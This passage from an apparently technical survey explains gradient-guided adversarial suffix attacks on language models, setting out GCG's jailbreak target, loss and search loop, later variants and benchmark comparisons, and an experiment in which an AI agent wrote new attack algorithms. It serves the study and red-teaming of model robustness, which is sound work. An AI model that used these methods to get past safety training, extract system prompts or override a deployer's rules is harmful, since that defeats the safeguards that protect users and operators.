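The new triggers were slightly weaker but less obvious. In paired comparisons, people picked them as more natural in 78 per cent of judgements and the older kind in 11 per cent. But when crowd workers saw one text at a time, they called only 44 per cent of Song and colleagues' attack texts natural, compared with 83 per cent of unaltered texts.

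A trigger phrase that makes sense is also more likely to change the right answer. The trigger that reduced entailment accuracy to zero mentions some women taking a photo last month. Few premises entail that, so a model that stops predicting entailment may be classifying the altered hypothesis correctly. The zero accuracy in the table is therefore weaker evidence of model error than it would be for a meaningless string.

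Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, kept the token search but required the words to fit a common grammatical pattern, such as adverb, adjective, noun, and used a loss that penalised phrases with high perplexity under GPT-2. Their triggers cut a film-review classifier's accuracy from 91 to 4 per cent on positive reviews and from 89 to 12 per cent on negative ones. But the search allowed sentiment words, and one of the best triggers was "irredeemably disgusting garbage", an opening that might well lead a person to call the review negative too. Even "bad bad bad", which needed no search, cut accuracy on positive reviews to 38 per cent. The experiment shows that a token search can produce grammatical phrases, but it provides little evidence about whether such phrases cause real errors.

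### Short suffixes against newer models

Most of these targets were specialised classifiers, but general language models can also classify text. In *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025) attacked three small models used as classifiers, Qwen2-1.5B, Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama. Their search keeps a probability for every token at each position in the suffix and feeds the model an average of the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. Gradient descent adjusts the probabilities, and the most likely token at each position goes into the final suffix. To prevent a trivial solution, they barred the suffix from containing the label words, such as "yes".

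A four-token suffix found on Qwen2 cut that model's accuracy by 17 points on film reviews and 28 points on paraphrase detection, but by only about 6 points on inference and on questions about everyday physics. Applied to Phi-1.5 without a new search, it cut accuracy on paraphrase detection by 45 points, from 73 to about 28 per cent. These two accuracies add up to roughly 100, as they would if Phi-1.5 gave every pair of sentences the same answer before the attack and the opposite answer after it. The suffix may therefore have only reversed the default answer of a model that already couldn't do the task. Suffixes of four, six and ten tokens caused identical drops, which fits this explanation.

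Soor and colleagues conclude that worked examples in the prompt give partial protection. With four examples, Phi-1.5 stopped losing accuracy on paraphrases. But in their own results for Qwen2, the four-token suffix did more damage with examples than without them on all five tasks.

Evidence on how well older triggers would work against these models is also inconsistent. In Soor and colleagues' tests without examples, Wallace and colleagues' method lowered Qwen2's score by at most 3 points on any task. *Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models* (2025), which used the same model, tasks and suffix length, reports drops of 7 to 21 points for that method. Its own suffixes, found by reinforcement learning, were more effective than the older method on four of the five tasks but less effective on everyday physics.

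Larger models are vulnerable too. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals*, tested four open-weight models from 2024, each with seven to nine billion parameters. For each of 14,824 ordinary instructions, they found the model's most likely first token and scored a suffix by how much it lowered the log probability of that token, so the search didn't aim for any particular error. They trained a second, smaller model to propose suffixes with high scores. For each target model, they kept the suffix with the largest effect on a single instruction and added it to every question in nine benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following.

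Scores fell by 40.2 points on average, and they fell in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. This is surprising because the suffixes weren't selected for working on more than one input. In the same tests, Wallace and colleagues' method had almost no effect (+0.4 points), and GCG suffixes lowered scores by 24.3 points. But each method was used with its original objective, which for GCG was finding jailbreaks, so the comparison doesn't show which search would be best at making a model less useful.

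*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) attacked Jev, a deployed commercial product that answers a developer's question about a document with a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Jev's weights aren't public, so Liu and colleagues used only these probabilities. They still optimized a suffix for its average effect across inputs, in this case the mean probability of "no" on ten documents for which "yes" was correct. An evolutionary search made random edits to the best suffixes so far and tested up to 5,000 candidates per dataset, or about 50,000 queries. No suffix could contain words that named the subject of the question, so the correct answer stayed the same.

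Across nine datasets, one suffix per dataset changed 43 per cent of Jev's confident, correct answers on new documents. The share ranged from 10 per cent for sports news to 67 per cent for chemistry patents. A neutral note of a few words changed none. A separate search for each document succeeded only 32 per cent of the time, though it had a smaller budget of 2,000 candidates.

Wallace and colleagues had left open whether a trigger could cause errors on unrelated tasks. Jev is a good test because one model handles whatever question the developer writes. On average, a suffix found on one dataset changed 18 per cent of the answers on another dataset with a different question. The most effective suffix was found on full scientific papers, with a question about computer science. It changed half of the answers on new papers from the same dataset, but 90 to 100 per cent on five other datasets, including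 news stories and patents. The exact wording mattered, as no altered version of the suffixes that Liu and colleagues tried changed more than 4 per cent of the answers. They also tried five common prompt injections that told Jev in plain English to give the wrong answer, but these changed no answers.

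## GCG: searching for a suffix that draws out a chosen reply

GCG uses the same kind of gradient-guided search as universal triggers, but it is meant to make a chat model answer a request it would normally refuse. Zou and colleagues took nearly every part of the method from earlier work, though earlier searches had mostly failed at this. GCG did better partly because of the reply it targeted and partly because of how it chose which swaps to test.

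### AutoPrompt, a search for better wording

GCG's closest ancestor is *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), which studied what models such as BERT learn in pretraining and wasn't meant as an attack. These models fill in blanks, so a researcher can test one on sentiment by putting "this movie was" and a blank after a film review, then comparing the probabilities of "fantastic" and "terrible". But the answers depend heavily on the wording around the blank, so a low score may only mean that the researcher chose poor wording.

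AutoPrompt searches for a few trigger tokens to put between the review and the blank, using the same tokens for every review. Its search is a variant of the one by Wallace and colleagues, but it raises the probability of the correct label instead of a wrong one. It still works on one trigger position at a time, using the gradient to shortlist tokens and the model to choose among them.

A nonsensical string drew out the models' ability better than a sensible phrase did. The best wording for RoBERTa, a larger relative of BERT, was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With it, the model labelled 91.4 per cent of test reviews correctly, against 85.2 per cent with "this movie was". For BERT the figures were 82.3 and 63.2 per cent. Some of the gain may come from the words that stood for each label, which the program also chose. Those for positive reviews included "marvelous" and "Cris".

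### ARCA, a search over prompts and outputs

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, used a similar search to look for failures. Someone who audits a model before its release may know what kind of failure to look for, such as a French prompt that the model continues in English, without knowing the exact words. Their algorithm, ARCA, therefore searches for a prompt $x$ and an output $o$ together, and tries to maximise

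$$\phi(x, o) + \lambda \log p(o \mid x)$$

In this example, $\phi$ is high if $x$ looks French and $o$ looks English. The other term is high if the model is likely to continue $x$ with $o$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Like AutoPrompt, ARCA changes one position at a time and runs the model on a shortlist of tokens. To rank tokens for the shortlist, ARCA averages the gradients at several random tokens, whereas AutoPrompt uses the gradient at the current token. For positions in the output, the gradient reflects how a token affects the text after it but not how likely the token is given the text before it, so ARCA takes that probability directly from a forward pass.

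To compare search methods, Jones and colleagues fixed the output and searched only for a prompt. When the outputs were toxic comments three tokens long, ARCA succeeded 58 per cent of the time on GPT-2 and AutoPrompt 29 per cent. These rates exclude comments for which no method ever found a prompt; with those included, both methods failed more than half the time. Searches for prompts that lead to senators' names also turned up outdated facts. GPT-2 continued "Florida governor" with "Rick Scott", who had already left that office.

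GPT-2 was an easy target. It had no safety training, and the attacker controlled the tokens immediately before the output.

### Why attacks on chat models failed

In a chat, the software adds a marker after the user's text, so the attacker no longer controls the last tokens before the reply. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tested ARCA under this restriction. They let it choose 30 tokens and tried to get one to three tokens of toxic text in reply to a harmless conversation. With the attack tokens placed after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84 per cent of the time on GPT-2 and 61 per cent on LLaMA, neither of which had safety training. The rate was 8 per cent on Vicuna, a version of LLaMA that Carlini and colleagues describe as fine-tuned to avoid toxic output. Placing the attack tokens before the question reduced the success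 rate on LLaMA to 2 per cent.

Vicuna might have been robust, or the attack might have been too weak to expose its flaws. To find out how good the attacks were, Carlini and colleagues constructed problems that they knew had solutions. They took pieces of text from Wikipedia, put up to a million token sequences in front of each, and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. GPT-2 almost always follows "Barack" with "Obama", for example, but after "The first name [Barack" it will probably close the bracket. They made the rarest token the target, and the attack had to find any sequence that produced it. ARCA solved only 11.1 per cent of these problems, and only 30.6 per cent when it could use ten times as many tokens as the known solution.

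These tests show that the search was weak, but not that Vicuna had a weakness to find, because brute force was too expensive on any model larger than GPT-2. Better evidence came from models that accept images as well as text, some of them built on Vicuna. When Carlini and colleagues optimised the pixels of an image, these models produced the toxic text every time. Such a model converts the image into vectors that it processes alongside the text's embeddings, so some vectors could clearly make it misbehave. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search could find ordinary tokens that did the same. A month later GCG proved them right. (Carlini and Nasr were among its authors too.)

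### Choosing the target string

The attacker first chooses which reply to aim for. Suppose a user asks for an insulting poem about a neighbour and the model refuses. GCG's target string would be only the opening of a compliant reply, "Sure, here is an insulting poem about your neighbour". Zou and colleagues expected that a model that started this way would usually go on to comply, and Carlini and colleagues had already seen that a toxic opening tends to lead to more toxic text.

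Using a complete poem as the target would make the search harder for no benefit. The attacker would have to write the poem first, and the model might be much more likely to produce a different poem that would work just as well. The attacker also couldn't reuse the poem as a target for other requests.

A target of just "Sure" has the opposite problem. Zou and colleagues point out that a suffix could make "Sure" likely by changing the subject. If the suffix were an instruction to forget the request and tell a joke, for instance, the model would agree and do that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a suffix gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9 and the rest of the full target a probability of 0.0001, while another suffix gives each part a probability of 0.5. The table shows each suffix's loss with each target.

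| Suffix | Loss, target "Sure" | Loss, full target |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the subject | 0.11 | 9.32 |
| Gets the poem | 0.69 | 1.39 |

The target reply repeats the request because a search with only "Sure" as its target would select the suffix that produces a joke instead of the one that produces the poem.

GCG suffixes can still lead a model off the subject. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that suffixes optimised on two Qwen2.5 models got compliant answers about topics unrelated to the harmful requests, such as Marvel characters and fitness tips. The attack was more effective on Llama-3.1-8B. Each suffix was optimised to work on 25 requests, which is harder than finding one for a single request.

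GCG's loss is the negative log probability of the target string, written here as a sum over its $H$ tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(x^\star_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n},\, x^\star_{n+1:n+i-1})$$

The prompt $x_{1:n}$ now includes the suffix. Each term is calculated as if the model had already produced the earlier target tokens, so the program can put the whole target after the prompt and get every term from a single forward pass, without generating a reply. Nothing after the target affects the loss, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that the model will write the poem.

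### The search loop

The search starts with 20 filler tokens after the request, such as a row of exclamation marks. It then repeats these steps:

1. Run the model forward and backward once on the request, the current suffix and the target. This gives a slope for every token in the vocabulary at every suffix position.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative slopes.
3. Make 512 copies of the suffix. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
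4. Run the model on all 512 copies to get their true losses.
5. Make the copy with the lowest loss the new suffix.

Zou and colleagues repeated the loop 500 times. The models they attacked have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix has about 640,000 possible single swaps. The shortlists contain 5,120 of these, 256 for each position, and GCG evaluates 512 of them at each step. Over 500 steps, it makes 256,000 evaluations, plus 500 forward and backward passes for the gradients. Testing every possible swap at each step would take about 320 million evaluations.

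GCG uses the gradient only to fill the shortlists. It can skip HotFlip's subtraction of the current token's slope, which is the same for all candidates at a position and so doesn't affect their order. The subtraction would matter if GCG used these scores to compare swaps at different positions, but it draws tokens from the shortlists uniformly at random and compares the resulting swaps by their true loss.

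The published algorithm replaces the current suffix with the best of the 512 copies even if that copy is worse, so the loss can go up from one step to the next. This may help the search move on from a suffix that no single swap would improve, but the last suffix isn't necessarily the best one found.

The search chooses tokens, but an attacker using a chat window has to type text, which the tokeniser may split into different tokens. For example, if the search puts "to" and "day" next to each other, the tokeniser will probably read them as the single token "today", so the model receives a different input from the one the search tested. Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, followed Zou and colleagues in restricting the search to ASCII tokens (unaccented letters, digits and common symbols) because this makes such mismatches less frequent.

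### What changed from AutoPrompt

AutoPrompt uses the same gradient and the same kind of shortlist, but it picks a position before it evaluates any swaps. GCG tests swaps at all positions and chooses the one with the lowest loss. Zou and colleagues call this a "seemingly minor change".

Suppose a suffix has four positions, and the best swap at each would lower the loss by 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3. If AutoPrompt picks the first position, it can't lower the loss by more than 0.1 in that step, however many tokens it tries there. GCG tries some swaps at every position, so it might find the one worth 0.9. But it tests fewer tokens at each position, about 26 of the 256 shortlisted with Zou and colleagues' settings, so it may miss the best one. In their experiments, GCG did much better than AutoPrompt with the same number of evaluations per step.

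GCG doesn't use ARCA's averaged gradients. Its developers thought that combining these with a search over all positions would probably improve GCG further, but they kept to the simpler method.

### Results on AdvBench

To test GCG, Zou and colleagues created AdvBench, which consists of 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful behaviours. The strings include threats, insults and false claims, and average 16 tokens. The attack succeeds on a string only if the model produces it exactly. The behaviours are requests, such as one for a tutorial on identity theft, and the attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply, which a person sometimes has to judge.

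To build AdvBench, Zou and colleagues wrote 100 strings and 50 requests, then repeatedly showed five of these to a language model without safety training and had it write ten more. AdvBench therefore reflects what one model produced by imitating a fairly small set of examples, rather than what people ask chatbots.

They ran a separate search for each of the first 100 strings and the first 100 requests. The optimised tokens made up the user's entire message in the string searches and followed the request as a suffix in the others. They ran AutoPrompt with the same target strings, number of tokens (20) and number of steps. The table gives the success rates as percentages.

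| Goal | Model | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful string | Vicuna-7B | 25 | 88 |
| Exact harmful string | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3 | 57 |
| Compliance with a request | Vicuna-7B | 95 | 99 |
| Compliance with a request | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 45 | 56 |

GCG's advantage over AutoPrompt is very large for exact strings but much smaller for requests, where many different replies count as success. On Vicuna, AutoPrompt's success rate on requests was already close to 100 per cent. On Llama 2, the difference of 11 points could be partly chance, since there were only 100 requests.

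The results for AutoPrompt also suggest that the new algorithm isn't the only reason GCG succeeded where earlier attacks had failed. AutoPrompt dates from 2020 and did worse than ARCA on GPT-2. Yet it got Vicuna to comply with 95 per cent of harmful requests, while ARCA got toxic text from Vicuna only 8 per cent of the time. In their test of ARCA, Carlini and colleagues wanted toxic words unrelated to the conversation. In Zou and colleagues' test of AutoPrompt, the user has asked for the harmful content, and the suffix only has to make the model start by agreeing. That is probably much easier, so the choice of target seems to explain much of the improvement on Vicuna, though a better search was essential for making models produce exact strings.

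Zou and colleagues wondered why nobody had used such a simple method before. They thought researchers had concentrated on fooling text classifiers, where an attack using a string of junk proves little.

Researchers still use GCG as a standard test, although Vicuna and Llama 2 are models from 2023. Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, ran it for 150 steps on 50 AdvBench requests. According to an automatic judge, it succeeded on 54 per cent of the requests with a model based on Llama-2-7B and on 28 per cent with one based on Llama-3-8B. They call the underlying models "pretrained" in one place and "safety-aligned" in another, so it is unclear how much safety training the suffixes had to overcome.

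### Aiming at other outputs

The GCG loop can be run with any target reply, not only agreement to a harmful request. Geiping and colleagues used GCG on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with a range of other targets. An attack of 256 optimised tokens made the model reply with a fixed sequence of random numbers every time. A 64-token suffix made a car dealer's chatbot promise a full refund in every trial, although its system prompt repeatedly forbade refunds. Other suffixes made the model reveal its system prompt or end the conversation immediately.

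One of their attacks was meant to waste computing power. The target was "Hello There" repeated 24 times, and the average reply grew from 128 tokens to 6,019. The model started repeating the phrase, then continued with gibberish.

The loss doesn't have to involve a target string. Many services speed up a large model by having a faster method guess the next few tokens, which the large model then checks all at once. *Speedbumps* (Jones, Yuan and Maffeis, 2026) searches for a suffix that makes the large model reject more of these guesses. In the worst case, the large model needed 3.2 times as many forward passes per token.

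GCG also has uses other than attacks. Dinh Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, wanted models to answer from a document even when it contradicts what they learned in training. They tested this with false passages, such as one stating that the BBC develops macOS. They kept only questions on which the model had rejected the passage, then used GCG to find a 20-token addition to the passage that would make the model give the passage's answer. With 100 steps per question, the additions worked on nearly all questions in their main dataset for three models with seven to nine billion parameters.

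The additions mostly worked by getting the models to take their answer from the passage. When Dinh Ho and colleagues masked the false answer in the text, most of the effect disappeared, and when they replaced it with another name, the models gave that name instead. They also wrote ten plain instructions to replace the optimised tokens. The best of these scored 99.4 per cent on Gemma-2-9B, slightly above GCG's 97.8, but GCG did better on the other two models. The instructions' success varied widely with their wording, and one that worked well on one model could be among the worst on another.

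## Other ways to search, compared at equal cost

A standard GCG run tests 256,000 suffixes, and each test takes a forward pass through the model. Researchers have looked for ways to find better suffixes with the same computation, or equally good ones with less. Some methods use gradient descent on mixtures of tokens, others keep GCG's loop and improve parts of it, and others use no gradients. Most of these methods beat GCG in the papers that introduced them, but the papers use different compute budgets and criteria for success. *Claudini* (2026) compares 33 methods with the same compute budget and reports an experiment in which AI agents wrote new ones.

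### Mixtures of tokens

Soor and colleagues' suffix search fed the model weighted averages of token embeddings instead of single tokens, so that it could use ordinary gradient descent. Researchers call this a continuous relaxation. If token $j$ has the embedding $E_j$ and the weight $\pi_j$, and the weights add up to 1, the mixture at one position is

$$e(\pi) = \sum_j \pi_j E_j$$

When the search ends, the attacker has to turn each mixture into a single token, and this rounding can undo everything the search gained.

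Rounding a mixture of tokens to a single token can undo the search's progress, as the two-number embeddings from the HotFlip example show. The current token is at $(1, 0)$, with a loss of 1.25, and candidate B is at $(2, 1)$. Suppose there is also a token D at $(-1, 0)$. A mixture of one third B and two thirds D lies at $(0, 1/3)$, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.83. Rounding to the token with the largest weight gives D, whose loss is 1.25, the same as at the start. Rounding to the nearest embedding would instead give candidate C, at $(0, 0.5)$, with a loss of 0.875. But with real embeddings, the nearest token is often far from the optimised point.

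Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, tried to reduce this gap with an attack on classifiers called GBDA. It keeps a score $\Theta_j$ for every token at each position. Before each step it adds random noise $n_j$ to the scores and turns them into weights:

$$\tilde{\pi}_j = \frac{\exp((\Theta_j + n_j)/T)}{\sum_v \exp((\Theta_v + n_v)/T)}$$

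At a low temperature $T$, one token gets nearly all the weight, so most inputs in the search are close to real text. The loss also penalizes high perplexity and changes in meaning. When the search ends, the program samples texts according to the final scores and tests each one. Guo and colleagues warn that some of these texts will fail even if the relaxed loss is low, so the program keeps sampling until it fools the classifier or reaches a limit. GBDA reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on AG's News to 2.5 per cent, compared with 10.6 per cent for BERT-Attack.

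Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, round to the nearest real tokens at every step instead of only at the end. They were looking for text prompts that would make an image generator reproduce a given picture, not for attacks. Earlier methods that rounded at every step moved each embedding a little, then replaced it with the nearest token's embedding before the next step. If the move was too small to reach another token, rounding cancelled it and the search got stuck. Wen and colleagues' method, PEZ, keeps a continuous copy of the prompt. It computes the gradient at the nearest real tokens but applies it to the copy, so small moves add up until the nearest token changes. They took the idea from methods for training networks whose weights can have only two values.

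### Making the mixtures sparse

GBDA and PEZ did poorly against chat models. In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024), GBDA succeeded on 40 per cent of requests to Vicuna after 60 seconds on each, compared with 83 per cent for GCG. GBDA's random noise brings each sample close to a single token, but nothing pushes the underlying probabilities towards one token.

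Geisler and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack on image models. After each gradient step, the weights at a position may be negative or no longer add up to 1, so the program moves them to the closest valid set. This tends to set many of them to exactly zero. A further correction limits how widely the weight can spread, as measured by

$$1 - \sum_j \pi_j^2$$

This is 0 for a single token, 0.5 for two equally weighted tokens and 0.9 for ten. At every step the program also rounds the mixtures, measures the true loss and saves the best real suffix so far.

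PGD succeeded on 87 per cent of requests within the same 60 seconds. It took 28 steps per second, against 0.3 for GCG, which tests hundreds of candidates at each step. The comparison somewhat favours PGD, because Geisler and colleagues tried 128 combinations of settings for it and report no such tuning for GCG, and because they attacked 25 requests in parallel and divided the time among them. In one example PGD narrowed each position from about 65,000 possible tokens to 10, but it sometimes ran for many steps without finding a better real suffix. Geisler and colleagues conclude that real suffixes are much harder to find than mixtures.

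Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, also found that the loss rose sharply when they rounded freely optimised mixtures. Their attack, ADC, limits the number of tokens in each mixture to

$$S = \exp(m)$$

where $m$ is the number of target tokens that the model still gets wrong. With ten wrong, $S$ is about 22,000, which hardly restricts a search over Llama 2's 32,000 tokens. With three wrong it is 20. With one wrong it is 2.7, so some positions may mix three tokens and others only two. With none wrong, each position must hold a single token. The search therefore has plenty of freedom early on, and by the end there is little left to round.

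The next table compares this rule with fixed limits, giving success rates in per cent on AdvBench requests.

| Tokens allowed per position | Vicuna | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1 | 29.0 |
| 2 | 98.8 | 62.3 |
| 3 | 98.5 | 0.0 |
| Adaptive | 99.8 | 96.2 |

With a limit of 1, the search has no mixtures to move through. With a limit of 3, it failed on every request to Llama 2, presumably because the mixtures it found worked but their tokens didn't work on their own. The same limit was nearly harmless on Vicuna, so the effect of rounding depends heavily on the model.

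GCG succeeded on 53.8 per cent of these requests to Llama 2 with slightly more computation than ADC. But when the goal was to make Llama 2 produce an exact harmful string, ADC succeeded 32.6 per cent of the time and GCG 41.3 per cent. Hu and colleagues found that ADC slows down when the loss is low, so they made a version that runs GCG on its best suffix for a final 100 steps. This version reached 75.4 per cent with two thirds of GCG's computation. Mixtures seem to work well for getting close to a solution, after which token swaps work better.

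### Improving GCG's loop

GCG computes a new gradient at every step and discards the old one. Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, use a running average instead:

$$\bar{g}_t = \mu\,\bar{g}_{t-1} + (1 - \mu)\,g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$, and $\mu$ sets how much of the past gradients to keep. Momentum made little difference when each request had its own suffix. After 20 steps, success on Vicuna rose from 75.0 to at most 76.6 per cent, a gain no larger than the variation between runs. Momentum helped more when Zhang and Wei searched for one suffix for 20 requests, raising average success from 38.1 to 48.6 per cent. Each step in that search uses the gradient from a different request, so averaging over steps keeps any one request from having too much influence on the suffix. Results with momentum still varied by about 15 points from run to run.

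Most of GCG's time goes into measuring the true losses of its 512 candidates. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, first screen the candidates with a much smaller model, GPT-2. This only makes sense if GPT-2 ranks suffixes roughly as the target model does. To check, the program runs a small random sample of the candidates on both models and computes an agreement score $\alpha$ from the two rankings. The score is 1 if the rankings match, 0.5 if they are unrelated and 0 if one is the reverse of the other. The target model then tests only GPT-2's favourites, and their number is

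$$\frac{(1 - \alpha)\,B}{R}$$

where $B$ is the number of candidates and $R$ is a fixed divisor. With 512 candidates, a divisor of 8 and unrelated rankings, the target model tests 32 favourites besides the sample. If the models agree more closely, it tests fewer. The program measures agreement afresh at every step, because it can change a lot as the suffix changes.

Probe sampling cut the time per step on Llama 2 from 9.2 to 2.6 seconds. It also raised the success rate from 69 to 81 per cent, even though it screens candidates more roughly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the added randomness keeps the search from settling too early on a poor suffix.

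*TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes how GCG shortlists replacements. GCG ranks them by their predicted effect on the loss, which is the product of the gradient's length, the distance to the new embedding and the cosine of the angle between the move and the downhill direction. A distant token can therefore outrank a better-aligned one. For example, if the gradient has length 1, a move of length 5 with a cosine of 0.6 scores 3, while a move of length 2 with a cosine of 0.95 scores only 1.9. TAO-Attack first keeps the tokens with the highest cosines, then draws from these at random, favouring the ones with the largest predicted drop in loss. This doesn't prevent every bad swap. In the HotFlip example, candidate A had the best direction of the three and still overshot.

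TAO-Attack succeeded on all requests to Vicuna, Llama 2 and Mistral, whereas GCG succeeded on 98, 54 and 92 per cent. But TAO-Attack also changes the loss, so these figures don't show how much the new ranking contributes. I-GCG, an earlier method that Xu and colleagues tested, also succeeded every time. It can change several positions in one step instead of one, but it too makes other changes, including using different target strings.

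GCG follows a single suffix for all 500 steps, and a poor early choice can leave it in a bad region of the search space. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the 500 steps into ten separate runs of 30 steps, then picks four of the resulting suffixes and continues each for 50 steps. The goal was one suffix that would work on many requests. A suffix can have a good average loss by doing very well on easy requests and badly on hard ones, so the program selects suffixes partly by their loss on the hardest requests.

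The search used 20 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and the final suffix was tested on 200. GCG's success rate on Llama 2 rose from 43.7 to 78.7 per cent. Using the new selection rule only to choose which runs to continue gave 55.0 per cent, and using it only to choose the final suffix gave 65.2 per cent. Much of the improvement therefore came from choosing better among suffixes the search had already found.

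SlotGCG, one of the methods in the *Claudini* comparison, inserts the optimised tokens inside the request instead of at the end. It chooses the positions using the model's attention, a measure of how strongly each part of the text influences the others.

### Search without gradients

Some methods need only the model's output probabilities. Random search changes some tokens at random and keeps the change if it makes the target more likely. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of suffixes and makes new ones by altering and combining the best. BEAST builds the suffix with a beam search, and RAILS, from 2026, also works without gradients.

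Doing without gradients saves very little computation. *Claudini* counts a backward pass as twice the work of a forward pass, so computing GCG's gradient takes as much work as three forward passes per step. Testing the 512 candidates takes another 512. Omitting the gradient therefore saves about 0.6 per cent of the work, but the program then has no guide to which of the 640,000 possible swaps to test. Gradient-free methods are mainly useful when the attacker cannot compute gradients.

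### Thirty-three methods on one budget

Published success rates are hard to compare. On Llama 2 and AdvBench, Zhao and colleagues, who developed probe sampling, reported success rates of 69 per cent for GCG and 81 per cent for probe sampling. Xu and colleagues reported 54 per cent and 56 per cent. Zhao and colleagues used a lenient test, counting any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success.

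*Claudini* compares methods without using a judge. Each method has to make a model produce ten tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, using 15 tokens that the method chooses and no other prompt. Random tokens have no meaning for an attack to exploit, so the task tests only how well the method optimises. Every method gets $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations per target. For a model with seven billion parameters, this allows roughly 300,000 forward passes, slightly more than a standard GCG run uses.

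The table gives the average loss per target token for 18 of the methods, over five models with two to eight billion parameters.

| Method | Kind of search | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| I-GCG-LSGM | GCG with altered gradients | 3.23 |
| TAO | GCG with new candidate ranking | 3.26 |
| Momentum | GCG with averaged gradients | 3.85 |
| MC-GCG | GCG with several swaps at once | 3.88 |
| Probe sampling | GCG with a screening model | 4.10 |
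| GCG | Token swaps | 4.43 |
| PGD | Mixtures | 4.44 |
| ADC | Mixtures | 4.47 |
| ARCA | Token swaps, one position at a time | 7.11 |
| Universal triggers | Token swaps, one position at a time | 8.23 |
| AutoPrompt | Token swaps, one position at a time | 9.24 |
| Genetic algorithm | No gradients | 10.52 |
| GBDA | Mixtures | 11.01 |
| PEZ | Mixtures | 11.21 |
| SlotGCG | GCG with tokens in other positions | 11.24 |
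| Random search | No gradients | 12.33 |
| RAILS | No gradients | 13.01 |
| BEAST | No gradients | 13.58 |

(The names are confusing here. MC-GCG is the part of the I-GCG mentioned above that swaps several tokens at once. I-GCG-LSGM comes from a different method that is also called I-GCG. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running vector that also passes straight through to the next layer. LSGM shrinks the part of the gradient that comes back through the layers' outputs, which gives the direct route more influence.)

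A model that gave every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 the same probability would have a loss of 11.5. Random search left the targets about as unlikely as that, and GBDA and PEZ did hardly better. GCG's loss of 4.43 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 per cent per token, and a loss of 3.23 to about 4 per cent. Both probabilities are far too low for the model to produce all ten tokens reliably.

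GCG's large advantage over AutoPrompt supports Zou and colleagues' view that testing swaps at all positions matters, at least when the target is an exact sequence. PGD and ADC looked much better than GCG in their developers' experiments, but on an equal budget they only matched it. ADC's loss on individual models varied widely around its average. It was 0.27 on the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, the best result of any method, but 8.62 on Qwen-2.5-7B.

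Much of the gain from refining GCG may also come from better settings. The researchers used Optuna to tune 25 of the methods on Qwen-2.5-7B, with 100 trials each. Tuning cut GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26, the same as TAO's with default settings. The best tuned method, I-GCG, reached 2.51. The settings chosen on Qwen raised ADC's average loss to 6.03. *Claudini* recommends tuning older attacks before comparing a new one with them.

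The ranking is weak evidence of which method is best for jailbreaking, because the researchers removed everything designed to overcome refusals so that they could test all the methods on the same task. The published random search puts the request in a long handwritten template, starts from strings known to work on the model and raises the probability of only the first target token, such as "Sure". In this test it had no template or known strings and had to raise the probability of ten random tokens. TAO came second even without its special loss function, which is better evidence for its ranking method than its perfect jailbreak scores. SlotGCG had no request to insert tokens into, so half of its 15 tokens became random filler that it couldn't change. An attack that only needs to make a model start with "Sure" may also need less precise optimisation than this test required.

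### Attack algorithms written by AI agents

The researchers then gave the same task to AI agents. The main one was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running in the company's coding tool. It had the code and results of all 33 methods. In each round it proposed a new algorithm, wrote the code, ran it on a few random targets and studied the losses. This approach differs from red teaming in which a model writes the prompts, because the agent wrote search algorithms rather than suffixes.

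By its sixth attempt, the agent had beaten the best method Optuna produced. After 100 attempts, its two best algorithms each had an average loss of 1.85 on new targets. The next table shows the losses of one of them, version 82, on each model.

| Model | GCG | Best earlier method, tuned or untuned | Agent's version 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.62 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 3.05 | 4.49 |
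| Gemma-7B | 5.04 | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.78 | 0.27 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.55 | 2.01 | 0.77 |

The improvement is large on Qwen and on Llama 3, which the agent never used during development. But on Llama 2, version 82 did slightly worse than plain GCG, even though the agent had spent 44 of its attempts on that model. The low average therefore doesn't mean the new algorithm is the best choice against every model.

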